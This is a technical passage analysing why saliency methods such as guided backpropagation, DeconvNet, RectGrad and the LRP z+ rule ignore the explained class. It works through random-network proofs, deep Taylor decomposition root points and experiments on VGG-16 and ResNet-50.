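Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also give nearly the same map for every class, but the rank-1 theorem can't explain why. That theorem is about products of matrices, and a matrix applied to the sum of two signals gives the sum of their separate results. Applying a ReLU to the backward signal breaks this additivity. In the two-pixel network described earlier, guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) for the logit 2a − b and (4, −2) for the logit −a + 2b. These maps add up to (6, 0), but the map for the sum of the logits, a + b, is (3, 0), so no single matrix can produce all three maps. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat the methods' insensitivity as a different failure from convergence to rank 1.

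The rank-1 collapse requires many layers, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet can reproduce the image with a single hidden layer if it has enough filters. Nie and colleagues proved this second result for a network with random weights.

### One hidden layer with random filters

Their network cuts the image into overlapping patches and applies the same N filters to each patch. Write yⱼ for patch j, a list of p pixel values, and wᵢ for filter i. The logit of class k is

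fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ [wᵢ · yⱼ]⁺

where Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the class. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. In the backward pass, each patch receives a weighted sum of the filters, and the map adds up the results wherever patches overlap.

The three methods differ in the weight Vᵢⱼₖ and the choice of filters. In a random network these are independent, so with many filters the sum is close to N times the average weight times the average filter. A copy of the patch appears only if neither average is zero.

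| Method | Average weight from the class | Average filter | Result for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero, since V is as often negative as positive | Points along the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet | Positive, since the ReLU removes negative weights | Zero, since silent neurons also pass the signal | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Points along the patch | A copy of the patch |

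The average filter of the active neurons points along the patch. Each filter is the sum of a component along the patch and a remainder at right angles to it. Only the first component affects whether the neuron is active, and it is positive for every active neuron. The remainder points in all directions equally often, so it averages to zero.

For example, with the eight filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, −0.7) and their negatives, the patch (3, 1) activates only the first four. These four add up to (2.4, 1), which points 4° away from the patch. All eight add up to zero, so DeconvNet recovers nothing here.

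With the averages filled in, guided backpropagation assigns each patch a multiple of

(c² / 2π) · yⱼ / ‖yⱼ‖

and the class k has dropped out, because the positive part of V has the same average for every class. The division by the patch's length ‖yⱼ‖ means that a dim patch comes back as strongly as a bright one with the same pattern. To conclude that the map is approximately the image itself, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length, and they ignore the borders. Without that assumption, the result is a copy with its local contrast evened out, which would still contain nothing about the class.

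According to the paper's acknowledgments, Leon Sixt found an error in the proof of this theorem. The published appendix still contains a small error, because it projects the filters of silent neurons onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, whereas the mask sets them to zero. Both versions average to zero, so the result for guided backpropagation still holds.

### How many filters it takes

The averages are exact only for infinitely many filters. Nie and colleagues give a bound on the number of filters needed that grows in proportion to the patch size p. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, they estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. Small patches therefore make the copy possible, and convolutional layers have them because each neuron is connected only to a small part of the image.

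They tested this on a 224×224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 7×7 filters, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while DeconvNet and the gradient gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three gave noise. They then shrank the image to 64×64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden neurons, but judged the result still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

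We can compare these findings with a rough calculation. If each pixel belongs to m patches, the random scatter partly cancels between patches, and the cosine similarity between map and image is about

1 / √(1 + π²(p − 1) / (N m))

| Random network | p | N | m | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 147 | 256 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 147 | 64 | 12 | 0.59 |
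| Fully connected, full-size image | 150,528 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, small image | 12,288 | 70,000 | 1 | 0.60 |

The formula is consistent with the clear cat in the first case and the noise in the third. It predicts similar results for the other two, but Nie and colleagues, judging by eye, found the convolutional map better. This might be because the larger picture gives a viewer more pixels to average over.

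The appendix gives 256 as the usual number of filters in VGG-16, but the relevant layer is the first, which has only 64. Its patches are also smaller, with 27 values, and each pixel belongs to nine of them. The formula again gives about 0.83, so the smaller number of filters does not change the conclusion about guided backpropagation.

### DeconvNet gets the image from max-pooling

In a network without max-pooling, DeconvNet's map for class k is

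W₁ᵀ [ W₂ᵀ [ … [Wₙᵀ vₖ]⁺ … ]⁺ ]⁺

This formula contains the weights and the class but no activation, so the network gives the same map for every photograph. Nie and colleagues' formula for one hidden layer confirms this, since the image patches drop out of it for DeconvNet. In their theorem the map is random noise because the weights are drawn at random. Once the weights are fixed, a second photograph would produce the same noise as the photograph of the cat.

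Zeiler and Fergus start the backward pass from the activation of one neuron instead of a 1 at a class. A stronger activation scales the whole map by a positive factor, which normalisation removes. If they pick the position where a filter responds most strongly, the image also determines where the pattern appears, but the pattern itself stays the same apart from border effects.

Their own network did have max-pooling. They wrote that the recorded positions of the maxima, which they call switches, are "peculiar to a given input image", so the reconstruction resembles a piece of that image. Springenberg and colleagues concluded that DeconvNet needs no input image when the network has no pooling. They ran it without one to see what the first three layers of their network had learned. They wrote that it failed in the higher layers because no single image activates those neurons the most.

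They also replaced the strides of their trained network with 2×2 max-pooling, so that they could run each method with and without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, but DeconvNet failed completely without switches. They suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs replaces the switches in guided backpropagation. Adding the pooling only after training could have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

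A switch can replace the missing mask because the largest activation in a window is usually above zero. If the four neurons in a 2×2 window were each independently active half the time, all four would be inactive only one time in sixteen, so DeconvNet would mostly send the signal through active neurons. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random convolutional network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. In a random VGG-16, which has several max-pooling layers, both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the cat.

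The substitute is imperfect because a window may contain several active neurons, only one of which gets the signal. It may also contain none, and then the signal goes through an inactive neuron whose filter points away from the patch. This happens more than one time in sixteen in smooth areas of a photograph, where neighbouring neurons tend to be active or inactive together. Nie and colleagues think these mismatches might explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

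### From random to trained networks

A trained network's weights are not independent draws, so the theorem does not apply to it. In particular, the proof needs the class weights to be unrelated to the filters, and training relates them. The eight filters above show that training could in principle make the map depend on the class again. Suppose class A has a positive weight only on the filter (1, 0), and class B only on (0, 1). For the patch (3, 1), guided backpropagation then gives (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

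Nie and colleagues argue separately that in trained networks, filters respond to particular structures, such as edges in the first layer, so the forward mask deletes patches that lack them and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. They then argue that starting the backward signal from any neuron in the first dense layer of VGG-16 produces nearly the same picture, so the class weights that combine these neurons hardly affect the map. Their evidence is that two randomly chosen neurons have similar histograms of incoming weights.

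This evidence is weak because a histogram shows how often each weight value occurs but not which input it belongs to. For example, the weight lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical histograms but pass the signal to different inputs. Two neurons with similar histograms give similar pictures if their weights are also scattered at random over the inputs, but that may not be true after training. So the case against guided backpropagation in trained networks has to rest on experiments.

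In the largest of these, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. In a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, and slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. The small distances are good evidence that these two methods ignore the class. The large distance for the gradient is harder to interpret, because two pictures of unrelated noise are also far apart. It was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the classes mean nothing.

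Another experiment used an adversarial example, an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes the network misclassify it. VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. A user who asked why the network classified the image as a busby would have received nearly the same picture of a panda as before. The stability of these two maps is again the stronger finding, because the change in the gradient map could partly come from neurons that switched on or off, even without a new class.

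They also loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, leaving the layers above random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background with each further group of trained convolutional layers. Once all of these were loaded, adding trained weights to the dense layers made almost no difference. When they instead randomised only one layer of the trained network, the map became blurry if that layer was the first convolutional layer, kept much of the background if it was in the third group, and stayed clean if it was in the fifth.

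So guided backpropagation depends on the model, mainly on its early layers. A comparison with a simple vertical-edge filter supports this. The two kinds of picture look very similar, but guided backpropagation leaves out some background patches that the edge filter keeps. Nie and colleagues got similar results on ResNet-50, apart from a grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

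### RectGrad and the attempt to escape the proof

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed a stricter rule called RectGrad. They argue that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs in the forward pass, and that the backward pass should filter these out. At each neuron, RectGrad multiplies the activation by the incoming backward signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ, which is a percentile of all the products in that layer. Finally, it multiplies the result by the image and drops negative values.

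With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image with negative values removed, because the product of activation and signal is positive only when both are. Adding a small positive constant to every activation makes the same rule give DeconvNet multiplied by the image. Kim and colleagues nevertheless say that the proof by Nie and colleagues does not apply to RectGrad, because the product of activation and signal does not follow a normal distribution and the threshold varies from layer to layer.

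The mechanism behind the proof still applies despite both reasons. In a random layer, only the component of a neuron's filter along the patch affects whether the neuron passes the threshold. Among the neurons that pass, this component is still positive and the rest of the filter still averages to zero, so the average surviving filter again points along the patch. However, a high threshold leaves fewer survivors. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th percentile, which in a layer of 256 filters leaves about five per position on average and none at many positions. The sum over so few filters approximates the average poorly, and the class can influence which patches survive.

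Their observations fit this. With the threshold between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps barely changed and resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. Most activations are zero, so the threshold is close to zero throughout this range. They conclude that the percentile must exceed 80 for the map to highlight important regions "instead of reconstruct input images".

To test class sensitivity, they repeated the adversarial test on Inception V4, another image classifier. RectGrad's maps changed strongly in the main text's examples. In the appendix, they show others where neither RectGrad's maps nor those of the other methods changed much, and suggest that those images may have been close to the boundary between two classes. An adversarial change alters the activations as well as the class, and RectGrad's threshold uses the activations directly, so the test cannot determine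 which of the two changed the maps. Sixt and colleagues later counted RectGrad among the methods whose maps do not depend on the later layers.

### Alignment with the input, layer by layer

Zheng and colleagues propose a single theory for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule. All three methods drop negative signals or contributions in the backward pass, which they call the negative filtering rule. The result is a combination of the weights of active neurons that tends to point in the same direction as the layer's input. They call this input alignment.

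Analyzing the network layer by layer repairs a weak step in the older proof. To extend their result to deep networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal reaching the first layer of a random network is again normally distributed with mean zero. They ignore the effect of any single weight on whether its neuron is active, but their main theorem depends on adding up these same small effects over many filters. By the formula above, the cosine between signal and activations is too large to ignore, at about 0.3 for a random 3×3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels.

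The conclusion survives, and in one respect it improves. Suppose the signal arriving at each active filter is proportional to its activation wᵢ · yⱼ. For normally distributed filters, the average of the filter times its activation is then

(c² / 2) · yⱼ

This is a copy of the patch without the division by its length, so the proof no longer needs to assume that all patches have equal length. In the example with eight filters, the four active ones have activations 3, 1, 2.8 and 1.4. The sum of these four filters, each multiplied by its activation, is (5.94, 1.98), which has exactly the same 3 to 1 ratio as the patch.

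The z+ rule reaches a similar result by another route. With the activation hⱼ taken outside the sum, its formula for the relevance of input j is

hⱼ · Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₚ wᵢₚ⁺ hₚ) rᵢ

With many random neurons above, the sum is about the same for every j, so the relevance is roughly proportional to the activation hⱼ. The rank-1 theorem shows that z+ maps converge to one pattern. This calculation suggests that, when the upper layers are random, that pattern is the pattern of activations, which the layers below propagate to the pixels. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers therefore leaves the map largely unchanged.

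### What trained weights do to the alignment

Zheng and colleagues proved two theorems that derive the alignment from assumptions about the weights. They also checked VGG-16 for the alignment and for the orthogonality and lengths of its weight vectors. Orthogonality and length matter because the weighted sum of filters includes a direction once for every filter that points along it. If the active filters are orthogonal and equally long, the sum reproduces, without distortion, the part of the input that they cover. If many filters point in similar directions, or some are much longer than others, their directions dominate the sum.

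They also compared Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform weights in VGG-16, and reported the alignment in charts without exact values. In theory, the three should behave almost alike if they are centred on zero. A Gaussian and a ring have no preferred direction, so the average active filter points exactly along the input. Independent uniform weights fill a square or cube, so they point towards its corners slightly more often. For the patch (3, 1), uniform weights give an average active filter of (0.24, 0.056), which is about 5° from the patch's direction. This error nearly disappears with hundreds of inputs of similar size.

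Trained filters can depart much further from the ideal because they have preferred directions. If filters are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, the sum points along Σy instead of y. For example, the patch (3, 1) is the sum of its mean brightness, (2, 2), and its contrast, (1, −1). Suppose training has made the filters' variance nine times as large along the contrast direction as along the brightness direction. The sum then points along (2, 2) + 9 · (1, −1) = (11, −7), and its cosine with the patch falls from 1 to 0.63. The factor of nine is invented, but the effect agrees with what Nie and colleagues saw in trained networks, where guided backpropagation resembled an edge filter.

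Losing alignment with the image does not make the map depend on the class, because the matrix Σ describes the filters and is the same for all classes. Class information could enter only through a relation between the class weights and the filters. Both theories average over random weights and so leave this relation out.

### Information used or scores of importance

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information the model used, and that users should not read them as scores of each pixel's importance. The second conclusion follows fairly directly from the theory. If a pixel's value in the map is proportional to its value in the image, a bright pixel gets a high score regardless of its effect on the logit.

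The first half does not follow from the theorems. Guided backpropagation returns the whole image even in a random network, whose output has nothing to do with what the photograph shows. The alignment argument can establish that a map contains what the layers passed on, but the final decision can ignore much of that information. The faces in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of people and a dog are a likely example.

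Support for the claim therefore has to come from experiments on trained networks. In one such experiment, the background disappears as more convolutional layers are trained. This supports the claim because patches that the early layers delete cannot influence the decision. Zheng and colleagues also test whether the information in a map is sufficient for the model's decision, but a complete copy of the photograph would get a perfect score on such a test. To show that the model used a region, one also has to remove it and see the output change. On the present evidence, it is safer to say that these maps show information the early layers kept than information the model used.

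## Analysis of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the relevance rules

Bach and colleagues required the rules of LRP to conserve relevance, but many different rules do that, and they chose among them mainly by heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to give the choice a theoretical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They derive the z+ rule and some related rules from the Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a chosen point. If the derivation holds, users have a reason to trust the relevance maps that doesn't depend on how the maps look. Holzinger and colleagues (2022), whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, call LRP trustworthy because of its "theoretical underpinning".

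### One expansion for each neuron

The first-order Taylor expansion of a logit f around a point x̃ is

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) is zero, the sum alone approximates the logit, and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, because the two images then differ only in the building.

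Searching for a nearby root point of a whole deep network is slow and may fail. Sixt and Landgraf list two more difficulties that LRP's developers mention. The nearest root point may be an adversarial example, too close to the image for the difference to be interpretable, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy.

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore works one layer at a time. It treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, expands that function around its own root point, and assigns each term to the corresponding neuron in the lower layer. It repeats this step until the relevance reaches the pixels. Montavon and colleagues expected root points to be easier to find for these smaller functions than for the whole network.

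### From a search direction to a rule

Take an active neuron h = [w · x + b]⁺ whose relevance equals its activation. This is the case, for example, if the layer above only adds up activations and we expand that sum around zero. A root point must satisfy w · x̃ + b = 0, but a whole line or plane of points does so. To pick one, we start at x and move along a search direction v until the neuron switches off:

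x̃ = x − (h / (w · v)) v

The derivative of the neuron with respect to input i is wᵢ, so input i receives

wᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₚ wₚvₚ) · h

The rule now depends only on v. Setting v = w leads to the nearest root point and gives the w² rule. Setting v to x where the weights are positive, and to zero elsewhere, gives the z+ rule. Setting v = x gives LRP-0.

The table shows the results of applying all three to neuron b of the earlier two-pixel network. The neuron has weights (2, −1) and activation 3 for the image (2, 1).

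| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Distance from the image | Relevance of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² rule | (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.34 | (2.4, 0.6) |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.50 | (3, 0) |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (4, −1) |

Each row sums to exactly 3 because the neuron is linear between the image and each root point. Taylor's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

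Montavon and colleagues choose a rule based on the range of values the inputs can take. They use the w² rule for inputs of any sign and the z+ rule for non-negative inputs, such as ReLU activations, and they derive a third, the z^B rule, for pixels with a fixed minimum and maximum. The z+ rule suits ReLU activations because its root point never has a negative coordinate. The w² rule's root point can have one. For neuron a, with weights (1, 1), it is (0.5, −0.5), which no ReLU layer could output.

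Sixt and Landgraf object that the input range doesn't determine a unique root point. The table supports this, since all three root points for neuron b are non-negative and the w² rule gives the one closest to the input.

### The constant in the deep version

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance usually differs from its activation. To handle this, Montavon and colleagues use a "training-free relevance model", which assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a positive constant cₖ. The constant cancels out, so the one-layer rules apply to every layer. They acknowledge that cₖ varies with the activations, but argue that it varies only weakly. Sixt and Landgraf reply that cₖ cannot be constant for all inputs, and that it can be constant locally only if the root point stays close enough that the network's gradient does not change.

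Assuming a constant factor can change the relevance map. In the two-pixel network, the z+ rule gives all the relevance of the logit 2a − b to neuron a. This relevance equals a(2 − b/a), and the factor 2 − b/a is 1 for the image (2, 1). If we treat the factor as constant, the pixels receive (2, 1), the usual z+ map. But b also depends on the pixels, and near this image 2a − b equals 3x₂. Expanding this function around the root point (2, 0) gives (0, 3), the same as gradient × input, so the first pixel's relevance in the z+ map comes from the assumption of a constant factor, not from Taylor's theorem.

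Montavon and colleagues also proposed learning the relationship with a min-max relevance model, a small trained network that predicts each neuron's relevance from the activations below it and the relevance above it. They compared this model with the training-free version on pairs of handwritten digits, where a classifier with two layers of nonlinearity had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Both versions gave maps of similar quality, which is some evidence that the constant does little harm in a shallow network. They used only the training-free version for the large ImageNet classifiers.

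On those classifiers, they found that the maps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet looked very similar, and they counted this as a strength, because the method seemed not to depend on the architecture. The maps may well be similar because two good classifiers respond to the same parts of a shark, but a method that ignores the later layers would also give similar maps.

### Where a root point may lie

Sixt and colleagues had attributed the z+ rule's insensitivity to its convergence to a rank-1 matrix. Sixt and Landgraf then asked whether the theory behind the rule was also at fault. They analysed the exact recursion, without the constant cₖ, so that their results would apply to every choice of rule.

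A ReLU network is piecewise linear. A linear region is a connected set of inputs at which the network has the same gradient. The first-order Taylor expansion is exact inside the region, but its error is unbounded outside, because the gradient there can be completely different. According to their Proposition 1, the root points of a layer's relevance must lie in the linear region of the part of the network above that layer. Splitting the network into layers would then give no more freedom in choosing root points than expanding the whole network at once, and the root points would have to stay just as close to the input.

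This is true for a layer's relevances taken together if relevance is conserved, because they then add up to the logit and a sum of linear functions is linear. It can fail for a single neuron. Suppose the logit of the two-pixel network is a + b, so that the relevance of neuron a is a. This function is linear wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive, so we can expand it around (−1, 1) without error, which assigns the pixels relevances of 3 and 0. Yet neuron b switches off on the way to that point, and the network's gradient changes from (3, 0) to (1, 1). Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any point on the neuron's active side when they derive the one-layer rules. Giving each neuron its own root point therefore allows some freedom in choosing root points, as Montavon and colleagues hoped. Deeper networks probably allow less, because a neuron's relevance also depends on which neurons are active above it.

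Another objection concerns the biases. Montavon and colleagues do not allow positive biases, so that an all-zero input gives a zero output and can serve as a root point. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the gradient may be zero at the origin, which puts it in a different linear region from the input. For instance, the neuron [x − 1]⁺ has a gradient of 1 at the input x = 3 but is flat between 0 and 1. The objection is correct but does not affect the derivation of the rules in the 2015 paper's supplement, where each rule has its own search direction and uses the root nearest to the input along it. For this neuron, that root is 1, at the edge of the input's linear region.

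A smooth activation function such as softplus would remove the regions and allow root points anywhere. But each layer's expansion would then add another order of derivatives, so a network with n layers would need derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf consider it unclear how such long chains of derivatives would behave.

### Constant root points lead back to the gradient

Expanding the logit around a root point h̃ in the last hidden layer gives neuron j the relevance

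Rⱼ(h) = (∂f/∂hⱼ) · (hⱼ − h̃ⱼ)

To go one layer further down, we need the derivative of Rⱼ. If h̃ⱼ stays fixed when h changes slightly, the derivative with respect to hⱼ is just ∂f/∂hⱼ, and the derivatives with respect to the other neurons are zero. The next expansion multiplies this by the layer's weights, exactly as the chain rule does for the gradient. With constant root points in every layer, the map at the pixels is therefore

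∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, apart from any relevance left over at the root point itself. If x̃ is zero, this is gradient × input. This is Proposition 2 of Sixt and Landgraf, and it extends the known equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input to all root points that are locally constant.

Keeping the root point constant within each linear region is a natural choice, since one search per region would be enough and the theory allows the root point to jump between regions. But the theory then permits the gradient multiplied by a difference, which undermines the claim that it produces something more stable than the gradient. This is not a reason to distrust the resulting map, because gradient × input can respond to the class and to the later layers.

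### Moving root points can shift the map

If the root point moves when the layer's input changes, the derivative gains a term:

∂Rⱼ/∂h = (∂f/∂hⱼ) · (eⱼ − ∂h̃ⱼ/∂h)

Here eⱼ is a list of zeros with a 1 at position j. The theory restricts where a root point may lie but not how fast it may move, so the last term can take any value. Sixt and Landgraf conclude from this that the theory could justify any explanation.

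Their argument rests on the formula, but we can check it on the two-pixel network with the logit 2a − b, which equals 3x₂ near the image (2, 1). As the root point in the hidden layer, choose (s, 2s) with s = 4 − (a + b)/3. This is always a root because 2s − 2s = 0, and for our image s is 2. Neuron a then has relevance 2(a − s) = 2, and neuron b has relevance 2s − b = 1. Both are positive and they add up to the logit. Written in terms of the pixels, they are

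- Rₐ = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 8
- R_b = 8 − 4x₁ + x₂

Expanding Rₐ around its root (1.5, 1) gives the pixels relevance scores of (2, 0), and expanding R_b around its root (2.25, 1) gives them (1, 0). The resulting map is (3, 0), which assigns all the relevance to the first pixel, although small changes to that pixel do not change the logit. If we instead expand both functions around (2, 0), which is also a root of each, the map is (0, 3). Both maps satisfy the theory because their scores are non-negative and add up to the logit, and every root point lies in the image's linear region or on its edge.

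The example works because the two neurons have different root points at the pixels. If they had to share a root point x̃, conservation would rule out the first map. The relevances of the hidden neurons add up to f for every nearby image, so their gradients add up to the gradient of f, and the map is always ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃), however the root points in the layers above move. Conservation is thus a stronger constraint than the critique suggests, but only if the neurons share a root point, and Montavon and colleagues explicitly give each neuron its own.

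"Any explanation" is also a slight exaggeration, because a pixel with no connection to an active neuron gets zero relevance whatever the root points are. Few pixels in a photograph lack such a connection.

### The test on a random network

To see where the root points of the usual rules lie, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. They left it untrained, with random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input.

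They tested LRP-0, the w² rule, the z+ rule and the gamma rule with γ = 1. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, as a compromise between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. By their reading of the theory, 100% of the root points should lie in the input's linear region, and no rule achieved this. With the gamma rule, 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. They also expected no root point to have the same network output as the input, since a root point should lack what the network detected. With the gamma rule, 13.85% had exactly the same output.

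There are two reasons to think 38.70% is too high. First, two points can have the same gradient and still lie in different regions, so passing the test doesn't prove that they share a region. Second, the count may include neurons with zero relevance. The root point of such a neuron is the input itself, so it passes the gradient test trivially and also produces identical outputs. If these neurons account for the whole 13.85%, only about 29% of the other root points pass.

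Other details may make the figure too low. A root point lies exactly where a neuron switches off, so rounding errors can decide which gradient the test finds there. The published pseudocode also differs from the derivation, in which the step from the input ends where the neuron's activation reaches zero. In the pseudocode, the length of the step depends on the neuron's relevance. If the relevance is twice the activation, the step is twice as long and ends where the neuron is already off. Both versions pass down the same relevance, so the close agreement that Sixt and Landgraf found with Captum, a standard software library, does not rule out this difference. If their experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the points it tested were not the theory's root points. Also, as the example with a + b showed, a point outside the network's linear region can still be valid for one neuron.

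Sixt and Landgraf say that one network is enough because they only want to disprove a general claim. This is reasonable for the claim that the standard rules always choose root points in the network's linear region, but the percentages do not carry over to trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in those classifiers, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. This is plausible, since a step large enough to switch off one neuron will usually switch some of the thousands of others. But the test can't show how inaccurate the resulting maps are, and an untrained network has no meaningful decision to explain.

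### What conservation and positivity can settle

A defender of the theory can answer that nobody chooses root points arbitrarily. Montavon and colleagues require a map to be consistent, which means both conservative (its scores add up to the output) and positive (no pixel has a negative score). Positivity amounts to assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class.

They also admit that these criteria are not sufficient. A map that divides the output equally among all pixels is consistent, and so is one that assigns the whole output to the first pixel. They consider it impossible to list every property of a meaningful map, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm. Once the rules are fixed, the training-free algorithm does give a single map for each image, and someone who uses the z+ rule can't change that map by moving root points.

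This defence works for the algorithm, but not for the theory as evidence that the algorithm's maps are right. The theory can still be useful, for example to show which root point each rule assumes. But if its free choices would let it justify (3, 0) as readily as (0, 3), then deriving a map from it is no reason to believe the map. The support has to come from whatever fixes those choices. For the z+ rule, that is the input range, the demand for positive scores and the constant cₖ. Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, where four axioms leave only one solution. A unique solution can still be wrong, but a critic knows which assumptions to dispute.

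Requiring positive scores also rules out the negative relevance that might have prevented the convergence to rank 1.

In later advice, LRP's developers no longer insist on positive scores. According to Sixt and Landgraf, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, recommends a mixture of LRP-0, the gamma rule and a version of LRP-0 with a small constant in the denominator, all of which can give negative scores. It advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask the person who will read the map what kind of explanation is "most understandable for him". Sixt and Landgraf take this to mean that the advice leaves the choice to the user.

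Researchers seem to have chosen rules more in response to observed failures than on the basis of the theory. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) found that maps depended on the class again when they used LRP-0 in the dense layers and kept the z+ rule for the convolutions. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) had recommended networks with fewer dense layers, because relevance could otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept as it was propagated back toward the input.

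## Experiments that change the explained class, the backward signal or the backward rule

The two proofs do not show how a trained network of ordinary depth behaves, because the rank-1 theorem concerns a limit and the result about guided backpropagation assumes random weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore experimented on trained networks. They kept the weights fixed and changed the backward pass by explaining a different class, replacing the backward signal with noise, or altering the backward rule.

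The experiments used three networks and 200 validation images. The smallest network has four convolutional and two dense layers and sorts 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 has several dense layers at the top, while ResNet-50 has only one.

### A random class in place of the true one

The random-logit test compares the map for an image's true class with the map for a class picked at random. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures are within small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16.

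Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture, and the two maps were almost identical. After scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, they report a difference of 0.000371. This is presumably an average per pixel, because the colour scale of their difference picture reaches −0.005 and a sum of absolute differences can't be smaller than one of its terms. An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of brightness, so the average difference is about a tenth of one level, which is too small to see.

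Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already observed this by visual inspection in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied the z+ rule to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with a special rule for the first layer, and explained each network's three most probable classes. They also made a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred, to ensure that the backpropagated score was positive. All four maps were almost identical.

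Few people had noticed this. Sixt and colleagues think one reason is that most images in the standard datasets contain objects of a single class, so a map that marks every object looks like a correct map of that class.

A low SSIM doesn't prove that a map responds to the class sensibly, because two noisy maps also differ. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) explained "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" for a photograph that contains both animals. They judged that LRP-0 marked the same areas for either class, as did the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. LRP-0 does not converge, but it gives speckled maps in deep networks.

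### Two random signals in place of the relevance

Comparing maps for a few classes can't show where in the network the class gets lost. Cosine similarity convergence (CSC), a measure that Sixt and colleagues introduced, follows the loss layer by layer:

1. Run the network on an image and keep all the activations.
2. At a chosen layer, usually the last, replace the relevance by two independent lists of normally distributed random numbers, v₁ and v₂.
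3. Send both lists towards the pixels under the method's own rule.
4. At every layer on the way, compute the cosine of the angle between the two signals.

They repeated this five times for each of the 200 images and took the median of the 1,000 results.

Let C be the product of the backward matrices that the signals v₁ and v₂ have passed through. If C has rank 1, it equals cγᵀ, so the signals become c times γᵀv₁ and c times γᵀv₂. Both lie along c, whatever their random values were. The paper concludes that their cosine is 1, but it can also be −1, because γᵀv₁ and γᵀv₂ may have opposite signs. Presumably the published medians use the absolute value of the cosine, because otherwise about half the results for a converged method would be near −1.

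The earlier two-neuron matrix, [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]], makes the signals for two classes more alike at each layer. The signals (1, −0.5) and (0.3, 1.2) start with a cosine of −0.22, which rises to 0.65 after one layer, 0.95 after two and 0.995 after three. The rotation matrix preserves the angle between the signals, so their cosine would stay at −0.22 at any depth.

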